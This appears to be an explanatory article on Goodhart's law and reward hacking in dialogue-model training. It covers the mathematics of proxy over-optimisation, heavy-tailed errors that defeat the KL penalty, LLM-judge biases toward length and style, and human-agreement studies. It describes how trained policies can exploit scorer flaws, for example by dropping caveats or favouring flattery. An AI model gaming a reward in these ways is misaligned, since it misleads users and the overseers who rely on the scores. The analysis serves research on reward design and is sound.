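Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people start optimising it. Skalse and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

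Mathematical models predict when a measure fails and how badly, which Goodhart's law doesn't specify. Their predictions depend on what they assume about a scorer's errors and omissions.

### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

The simplest model is best-of-n with a score that is partly right:

S = V + E

Suppose a reply's true value, V, and the scorer's error, E, are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Randomly chosen replies then have an average true value of 0.

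The highest of 16 draws from such a distribution averages about 1.77, so a perfect scorer choosing among 16 replies would gain 1.77. The noisy scorer gains less:

1. V and E each have a variance of 1, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 scores therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
3. V and E contribute equally to the variation in S, so on average half of any score is true value.
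4. The chosen reply has an average true value of 1.25 and an average error of 1.25.

Selecting the highest-scoring reply still helps, because its true value averages 1.25, compared with 0 for a reply picked at random. But its score is on average twice its true value, and the noisy scorer would need about 100 replies to match what a perfect scorer achieves with 16.

More generally, the gain is 1.77/√(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error. Averaging k scores for the same property changes that variance to

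σ² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

where ρ is the correlation between any two scorers' errors.

| Scores averaged | Correlation between errors | Error variance | Gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.44 |

Adding more scores helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Averaging three scorers with unrelated errors gives a smaller error than averaging any number of scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. If three LLM judges all overrate long replies, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error.

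A composite reward usually combines scores for different properties, which removes much of the benefit of averaging. Suppose the true value is the average of three unrelated properties, each measured by a score whose error variance equals the property's variance. Averaging divides both the error variance and the variance of the true value by three, so the gain is again 1.25 standard deviations of true value. The composite covers more of what matters, but it is no more precise than a single score.

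In this model, true value never falls as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Whether or Where?* for any normally distributed error that is independent of the true value. Such error slows progress but can't explain why true value eventually falls in over-optimisation.

### Leaving out something that matters

Maximising a proxy score can make outcomes worse when the proxy omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes and a person who wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the proxy rewards only some of them.

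The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Each further point in an attribute therefore uses more of this limit than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

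Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. These start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True value rises at first, because the measured attributes were scarce, then falls below where it began.

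Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that true value drops below any given level if at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough and every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns or rising costs typically satisfy the second condition. The choice of optimisation algorithm makes no difference.

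In a dialogue model, the limited resource might be the length of a reply. If the composite reward gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, training will tend to remove caveats, because they take up words that could have gone to reassurance. The result doesn't apply to an omitted property that improves along with the measured ones. For example, if users were satisfied only by accurate answers, leaving accuracy out of the composite would do little harm.

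One remedy in the paper is to hold every unmeasured attribute constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages all changes to the policy, including good ones. The other remedy is to revise the proxy during training so that it counts the attributes where a little more of the resource would add the most value. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the developer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep raising true value if the steps are small and the optimiser wastes no resources. But the developer has to know what people value most at each stage, which takes the kind of human judgement that automatic scoring was meant to replace.

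### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

A composite score can include every relevant quality and still fail to select a balanced reply. Suppose a user writes that their father has died and asks how long they have to cancel his phone contract. The model could reply with condolences but no deadline, the deadline alone, or brief condolences followed by the deadline. The scores below are invented.

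| Reply | Compatibility | Satisfaction | Sum, weight 0.3 on compatibility | Sum, weight 0.5 | Sum, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolences only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Deadline only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Both, briefly | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The combined reply can't score highest under any weights. If compatibility has weight w and satisfaction has weight 1 − w, the condolences score 0.1 + 0.8w and the bare deadline scores 0.9 − 0.8w, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more.

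A weighted sum never selects the combined reply because of where the three replies lie on a graph of compatibility against satisfaction. All three are on the frontier, meaning that no other reply beats them on both scores, but the combined reply lies slightly behind the straight line between the other two. Choosing the highest weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches a point, and it always touches one of the other two first. Weighted sums can select only replies on the convex part of the frontier, the part that bulges outward. If the combined reply scored 0.55 on both measures, it would lie in front of the line and win for weights between about 0.44 and 0.56. Taking the minimum or the product of the scores selects it even when it scores 0.45 on both.

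Despite this limit, a developer who cares only about average scores loses nothing by using a weighted sum. A policy that randomly gives half of grieving users condolences and the other half the deadline averages 0.50 on both scores, which beats the combined reply. But each user gets only one of those replies, so a weighted sum is a poor choice when every reply has to be acceptable in both respects.

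### How rare an unhackable proxy is

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected reward never lowers the expected true reward. They prove that if a policy can vary its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same reward. The second kind is useless for training.

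A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every reply correctly. Suppose three possible replies to a prompt have true values of 3, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 3, 2 and 0. A policy that gives the best and worst replies half the time each averages 1.5 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle reply averages 2 on the proxy but only 1 in true value. For a single prompt with at least three possible replies, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, and a learned score is unlikely to meet that condition.

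The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being linear in how often it takes each action. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise fastest in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Limiting the policies to those that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't prevent this, because their action probabilities can still vary a little in every direction.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model that a developer chooses among. A useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward then exists if a certain condition holds, but the developer's own proxy may not be one. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected it by adding the condition. The condition fails, for instance, if the saved versions differ only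 in how often they give one particular reply instead of another.

The same paper extends the analysis from wrong rewards to imperfect models of the environment, which mispredict what happens next. It proves that, on large sets of policies, such a model will nearly always reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, even when the reward is right. For example, if a simulated user thanks the assistant where a real user would object, training can favour the wrong policy even if the score measures satisfaction perfectly. Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies does not generally prevent this. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals of a given size become possible, which suggests that short simulated conversations are safer than long ones.

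Hackability is only weak evidence that training will lead to hacking, because the definition counts tiny reversals and switches that training would almost never make. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. Overrated bad replies matter more than underrated good ones, since training favours replies with high scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) attributes most examples in a well-known list of reward hacking cases to overly optimistic rewards. Its method therefore focuses on lowering rewards that are too high, using human comparisons between the trained policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy.

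### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to stop a policy from exploiting such overrated replies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose that, under the reference model, the scorer overrates a reply by more than t points with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces these replies with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The overrated replies then add at least 10 points to the average score, whatever the value of t. The last column shows another measure of distance, explained below.

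| t | Probability under the reference model | Share under the new policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 16.1 |

With β at 0.1, the penalty in the second row is about 0.0002 points for a gain of at least 10, yet the quality of 99.99% of replies is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but are no better than the original model in true value.

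If errors are normally distributed, a policy can't raise the average error by 10 standard deviations without at least 50 units of KL divergence. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

Heavy tails also undermine best-of-n. Gui and colleagues find that when true values lie within a fixed range, the outcome for large n depends on the error's tail. With normal errors, the chosen reply's true value approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the value of a random reply.

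A high score could come from a reply worth 1 with some error, or from a reply worth 0 with an error one point larger. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 5 is about 90 times less likely than an error of 4, so a score of 5 is strong evidence for the better reply. With the heavy tail in the table, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100, so a score of 101 is almost no evidence of the reply's worth.

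Even when scoring errors have light tails, maximising the score can favour bad replies if the errors vary more on those replies. Suppose half of all replies have a true quality of 1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other half have a true quality of 0 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The better reply gets the higher score in about 67% of mixed pairs. But among replies that score 6, the bad ones outnumber the good ones by about 1,500 to 1, because they need an error of only three standard deviations instead of five. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do worse than random selection in such cases. A satisfaction score could behave this way if its errors vary more on flattery than on plain answers.

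A bounded score can't have heavy-tailed errors in the relevant sense, so a composite of scores between 0 and 1 avoids this failure of the KL penalty. Log-probabilities and reward model outputs have no such built-in range. Developers can clip them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping distorts the score where rare, very large gains are real, as in stock trading.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a few replies that have become enormously more probable can dominate it. In the table, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

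Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the expected score can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also show that best-of-n limits the score, which makes sense because it can't make any reply more than n times as probable as before. Both results limit how much a policy can gain from extreme errors, but the replies with the highest scores may still be no better than average.

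### What theory can't supply: the size of real errors

Every number in these calculations depends on an assumed error. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, best-of-16 gains 1.58. If it is 2, the gain is 0.79. Researchers can't work out mathematically which value is closer for a given satisfaction score, how strongly its errors correlate with those of a quality score, or what the composite has left out. They have to compare the scores with a trusted judgement of the same replies.

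Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the rewards were broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained only 0.02 or 0.03 points of reward, while adding about 13 units of KL divergence. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the tests examined the distribution of rewards, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors probably depend on the true value, because the over-optimisation that has been measured would otherwise be hard to explain.

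A proxy score can be accurate on average but wrong about the highest-scoring replies, where errors matter most. In best-of-64, about half of the winning replies come from the top 1% of scores. A bound from Gui and colleagues implies that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% can change the result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the range of true values, but could change the result of best-of-1,000 by up to 63%. A test with 32 replies per prompt therefore can't show that selecting from 1,000 is safe.

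Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average, and all six involved writing code.

Scores alone may not reveal such failures. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts its selection rule to the shape of the highest scores, which requires no labels. Gui and colleagues didn't test that method, but they tested a simpler measure of how widely the top scores spread. It was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The correctness of the top-scoring replies predicted this with an AUC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did so with 0.97. Both require knowing which replies are good, which in open conversation usually means asking people.

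## Do automatic scores agree with human judges?

Researchers usually measure a scorer's errors with an agreement study. They collect a fixed set of replies, have both people and the scorer rate them, and compare the ratings. Such a study costs much less than a training experiment because it doesn't involve training a model.

### Measuring agreement

A rank correlation compares the order in which people and software place the replies, so the two can use different scales. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

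r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of replies and d is the difference between a reply's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If people rank five replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the software ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and r is 0.8.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the software gives the higher score to the reply that people prefer. In the example, the software disagrees with people on two of the ten pairs, so its accuracy is 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

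When raters assign labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two raters who each label a random 90% of replies safe will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement by measuring the raters' agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible.

People also disagree with one another, so a scorer can't match all of them. Its agreement with humans is therefore usually compared with how often humans agree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed on 73% of comparisons.

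### Word overlap and learned metrics, 2016 to 2021

Dialogue researchers once relied on BLEU, a score developed for machine translation that counts the runs of words a reply shares with a reference reply. But most messages have many good replies. If someone suggests seeing a film and the reference reply is a refusal, an enthusiastic yes may share no words with it and score zero.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested BLEU and similar scores on casual conversations from Twitter and technical ones about the Ubuntu operating system. For each source, the researchers used 20 conversations with five candidate replies each, including one drawn at random and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept ratings from 23 volunteers. The table shows Spearman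 correlations between the automatic scores and those ratings.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word runs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of average word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies, a correlation below about 0.20 is hard to distinguish from zero, so none of the scores showed a clear relationship with the Ubuntu ratings. Even BLEU's correlation of 0.36 with the Twitter ratings fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the".

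The human correlation of 0.95 overstates how well individual people agree because it compares averages over 11 or 12 people, which cancels much of their individual noise. The standard formula for averaged ratings implies that one volunteer would correlate at roughly 0.8 with the average of the others. That is a fairer target for software meant to replace one rater, but BLEU was still far below it.

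Later metrics, like the compatibility classifiers described earlier, used the conversation as well as the reply. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on 10 sets of human-rated replies and found that results depended heavily on the set. USR, which combines fluency, relevance and use of facts, had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings on one set of replies to everyday conversations, but only 0.06 on another set built from the same collection of conversations.

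The first set mixed human replies with those of a simple model, while the second came from stronger models. Scores agree with judges more easily when the replies vary widely in quality. For example, if a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the score's Pearson correlation with quality is 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29, even though the scorer is just as precise. Training can lower the correlation in this way by eliminating the obviously bad replies.

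Yeh and colleagues also averaged all the metrics, which gives a simple composite score. The table compares Spearman correlations for the average and for whichever single metric did best.

| Source of the conversations | Best single metric | Average of all metrics |
|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| PersonaChat | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DailyDialog | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.40 | 0.35 |
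| Twitter customer service and chat | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Averaging the metrics is a reasonable default because the best metric often changed, and a developer rarely knows in advance which one it will be. But on DailyDialog, the weak metrics lowered the average's correlation with human ratings to less than half that of the best metric.

Some metrics agreed with human judges much more closely about whole dialogue systems than about individual conversations. FlowScore, for example, had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ranking of 20 systems but only 0.14 with their ratings of single dialogues. Averaging over many dialogues cancels noise. Such a metric can help researchers compare finished systems, but reinforcement learning usually needs to distinguish individual replies to the same message, so the lower figure is more relevant to training.

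### LLM judges and their biases

LLM judges agree with people much more closely than the older metrics did. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

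The same study measured three biases in the judges of that time:

- Position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%.
- Length. The researchers padded answers containing lists by rewording the same items and adding them again. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
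- Own style. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, although the data were too limited to prove that the judges favoured themselves.

These models are all obsolete, but checking for their biases is still standard. Position bias is the easiest to handle, because a developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard inconsistent verdicts. If the order is random, position bias also acts mostly as noise in training, since the policy can't control where its reply appears. Training can exploit length and style biases because the policy can change both features of its reply. These biases are also harder to remove, because people sometimes prefer a longer reply for good reasons.

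Benchmarks apply the same kind of test to reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, whether a reply stays on topic, and cases with several equally valid answers. In most of the test, the reward model must score the one good reply above three worse ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of replies. The new format could explain much of that drop. If scores are normally distributed, a model that is right on 80% of pairs would pick the best of four replies only about 61% of the time.

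An LLM judge can also choose the right reply for the wrong reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges' written critiques with critiques by people who had rated the same pairs of replies. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialised judge's. In one example, a judge prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure, while the human critic objects to historical errors in the other answer.

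Such results are not surprising when there are only two options. Suppose a judge can assess 60% of pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. It will be right on about 80% of all pairs, and a quarter of its correct choices will be guesses. The exact percentages from Wang and colleagues are less certain, because the researchers relied on another language model to match critiques and had checked that method on only 49 examples. A judge's reason can also be valid even if the human critic didn't mention it.

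### High accuracy with many missed errors

Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness if most replies are good. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), language models played both a patient preparing for a colonoscopy and an assistant answering questions. A physician, a medical resident and a medical student checked the assistant's replies against a hospital's written instructions. Four LLM judges then assessed 252 of those replies from 50 dialogues. Their prompt included the full instructions and examples of common errors.

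Precision is the share of replies the judge flagged as incorrect that the human raters also found incorrect. Recall is the share of replies the raters found incorrect that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.1% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| o3 | 84.5% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1% | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The figures for the last three judges imply that about 40 of the 252 replies were incorrect. (Llama's published precision and recall are consistent with its accuracy only if the two were swapped.) A program that marked every reply as correct would have found none of the incorrect replies, yet it would have been about 84% accurate, which is better than two of the judges. DeepSeek-R1 classified only about five more replies correctly than that program would have, and it missed roughly 17 of the 40 incorrect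 ones.

The human labels were also imperfect. The medical raters agreed on 82% of replies, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged some real mistakes that they had accepted. In one case, the assistant had called Tylenol an anti-inflammatory drug, which is wrong but was harmless in context.

Kaumenova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 as a safety filter that replaced any reply it flagged with advice to contact the clinic. How well the filter worked depended strongly on which model had written the replies.

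| Assistant | Replies with errors | Caught by the filter | Replies with harmful errors | Caught by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 | 53 | 33 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 23 | 30 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| o3 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The filter caught 66% of the weakest assistant's faulty replies but only 20% of the strongest one's. The numbers for GPT-4.1 and o3 are small, but the pattern is plausible because a better assistant's remaining errors tend to be harder to notice. Many were omissions, such as failing to mention that the patient needs a driver. A judge used as a reward could likewise become less useful as the policy improves.

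### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

A correlation or an accuracy figure doesn't by itself show whether a judge is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or no answer:

1. At least three people label the same sample, typically 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
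2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher measures how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label does.
3. The judge earns a point if it matches at least as well as the absent person, and the person earns a point if the reverse is true. In a tie, both earn one.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share of points is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human work, with suggested values of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
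5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people compare two replies, their verdicts are A, A and "tie", and the judge chooses A. When the researcher sets aside the third person, the judge matches both remaining people and the third person matches neither, so only the judge earns a point. When the researcher sets aside the first person, that person and the judge each match one of the remaining two, so both earn a point.

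Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On comparisons of MT-Bench conversations, no model beat any of the three experts, even with the allowance of 0.2. GPT-4o earned a point on 77% of items, but the experts also earned points for ties. This result is not strong evidence that the models were worse judges than people, because the test was noisy. Each comparison had only about two human labels, so setting one person aside usually left a single label to match.

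Results also varied within a task. When the models rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed overall. All six models passed on whether replies were sensitive, but none passed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works when different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models, including recent ones, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step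 reasoning, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for some of the text tasks with the standard prompt. The last two columns give the panel's agreement after the judge replaced one person.

| Task | People only | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
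| Abuse in conversations with AI (ConvAbuse) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

No automatic judge passed either of the last two tasks with any prompt. People agreed almost completely on loneliness, so ambiguous labels can't explain the judges' failure on that task.

An automatic judge can pass the test on the whole pool of raters and still disagree with a smaller group. Four judges passed the test for conversational safety with their best prompts, but when Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Even random labels can pass when people barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. They also warn that it can't detect errors that the judge shares with people.

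### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge that can't replace people might still reduce the number of human labels a developer needs. Suppose the developer wants to estimate how often a model's replies are correct. The judge can assess thousands of replies, and people can check a small sample to correct the judge's systematic errors. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, this combination reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of up to

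1 / (1 − r²)

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

An example shows why even an accurate judge saves so few human labels. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are correct, and 90% of the judge's verdicts are too. In the best case for the developer, the judge's only mistakes are rejecting correct replies. It then rejects 20% of replies, half of them wrongly. This gives an r² of 0.44 and a reduction factor of 1.8, so the developer needs about 556 human labels instead of 1,000.

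Real savings are usually smaller because judges make both kinds of mistake. In the colonoscopy study, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, precision and recall imply an r² of about 0.24, which would save roughly a quarter of the labels. The limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge. But it applies to estimates of a model's average performance, so it doesn't show that a weaker judge is useless as a training reward.

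### Why agreement doesn't guarantee good training

Measured agreement between automatic scores and human judges applies only to the kind of replies the judges rated. As training changes the dialogue model's replies, that measurement becomes less reliable, as do the human ratings used to train a reward model.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a scorer that ranks every reply correctly trains a policy slowly if its scores vary little across the replies the policy tends to produce. A less accurate scorer whose scores for those replies vary more can therefore improve the policy faster.

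Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three replies, with true values of 1, 0.9 and 0. The rewards below are invented.

| Reply's true value | Accurate scorer | Less accurate scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The accurate scorer ranks all three replies correctly, while the less accurate one reverses the best two. But the less accurate scorer's rewards have about 2,400 times the variance. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the expected reward initially rises at a rate proportional to this variance, so training with the less accurate scorer would move the policy away from the worthless reply far sooner. With unlimited training, the accurate scorer would produce the better policy, because the less accurate one would eventually make the policy settle on the second-best reply.

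Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another, because the second may produce replies that all get similar rewards. A benchmark with a fixed set of replies can't detect this. GRPO partly avoids the problem by standardising rewards, but this can amplify noise.

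## Training experiments with automatic scores, judged by people

Training experiments test what happens when a model learns to raise an automatic score, whereas agreement studies test the scorer on replies that already exist. Researchers train a dialogue model on one or more automatic scores, then ask people to compare its replies with those of a model without this training. The human comparison is needed because a rise in the score alone shows only that the training algorithm worked.

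Most of these experiments are small. If training made no real difference and judges had to pick a winner each time, the trained model would still win at least 55 of 100 comparisons about 18% of the time, and at least 60 about 3% of the time. The models are also much weaker than current assistants, so some faults that training reduced, such as endless repetition, are less of a problem today.

### Three hand-written rewards in simulated conversations

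Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s often replied "I don't know", no matter what the user wrote. Their training data contained many such replies, which fit almost any remark. When researchers let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, the conversation soon got stuck, for instance with both copies repeating "See you later".

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, combined three scores meant to keep a conversation going. The first, ease of answering, is high when a reply is unlikely to draw a dull response:

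r_1 = −(1/8) · Σ_s (1/N_s) · ln p(s | a)

Here a is the reply, s stands for each of eight dull phrases that the researchers listed by hand, such as "I have no idea", and N_s is the number of tokens in s. The probability p comes from an ordinary next-line model. If that model gives the tokens of the dull phrases a typical probability of 10% after the reply, r_1 is 2.3. If the typical probability is 1%, r_1 is 4.6.

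Information flow penalises similarity between two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

r_2 = −ln cos(h_i, h_(i+1))

h_i and h_(i+1) are the network's numerical representations of the two turns. A cosine of 0.95, for near repetition, gives 0.05, while a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69.

Semantic coherence is a compatibility score with two parts:

r_3 = (1/N_a) · ln p(a | context) + (1/N_q) · ln p_back(q | a)

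The context is the last two turns, and q is the other speaker's most recent line. The first part is high when the reply is likely in this context. The second part uses a model trained in reverse, and is high when q is easy to guess from the reply. "I don't know" scores poorly on the second part because it could follow almost anything.

The total reward was

R = 0.25·r_1 + 0.25·r_2 + 0.5·r_3

None of the scores estimated user satisfaction. The information flow score also has no upper limit, since it keeps rising as the cosine approaches zero. A speaker can therefore earn reward by changing the subject, and Li and colleagues observed that the trained model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic.

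Training had three steps:

1. A network learned to predict the next line from the two lines before it, using about 80 million examples from film subtitles.
2. Reinforcement learning with the coherence score alone produced a second model that gave fewer stock replies.
3. Two copies of this second model talked to each other, starting from one of 800,000 subtitle lines that were easy to respond to. The conversations grew from two turns to at most five as training went on. The algorithm made replies more probable when the conversation containing them earned a high total reward.

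Three judges then assessed each item in a comparison between the final model and a baseline without reinforcement learning. The baseline generated candidate replies with an ordinary next-line model, then reranked them by how easily the previous line could be guessed from each one.

| What judges compared | Items | Final model better | Final model worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
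| How easy a single reply is to answer | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The result for single replies is hard to distinguish from no change. The win and loss rates amount to 200 wins and 180 losses over 500 items, and 380 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Judges did find the replies easier to answer, which was one of the properties the model was trained for. To "How old are you?", the baseline answered "I'm 16", while the final model answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

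The margin for whole conversations is far too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects how badly the baseline performed. The baseline's simulated conversations lasted an average of 3.4 turns before a dull phrase or heavy repetition ended them, compared with 4.5 for the final model, so many of the five-turn conversations that judges read had probably broken down before the end. The judges also read exchanges between two programs rather than talking to the model themselves.

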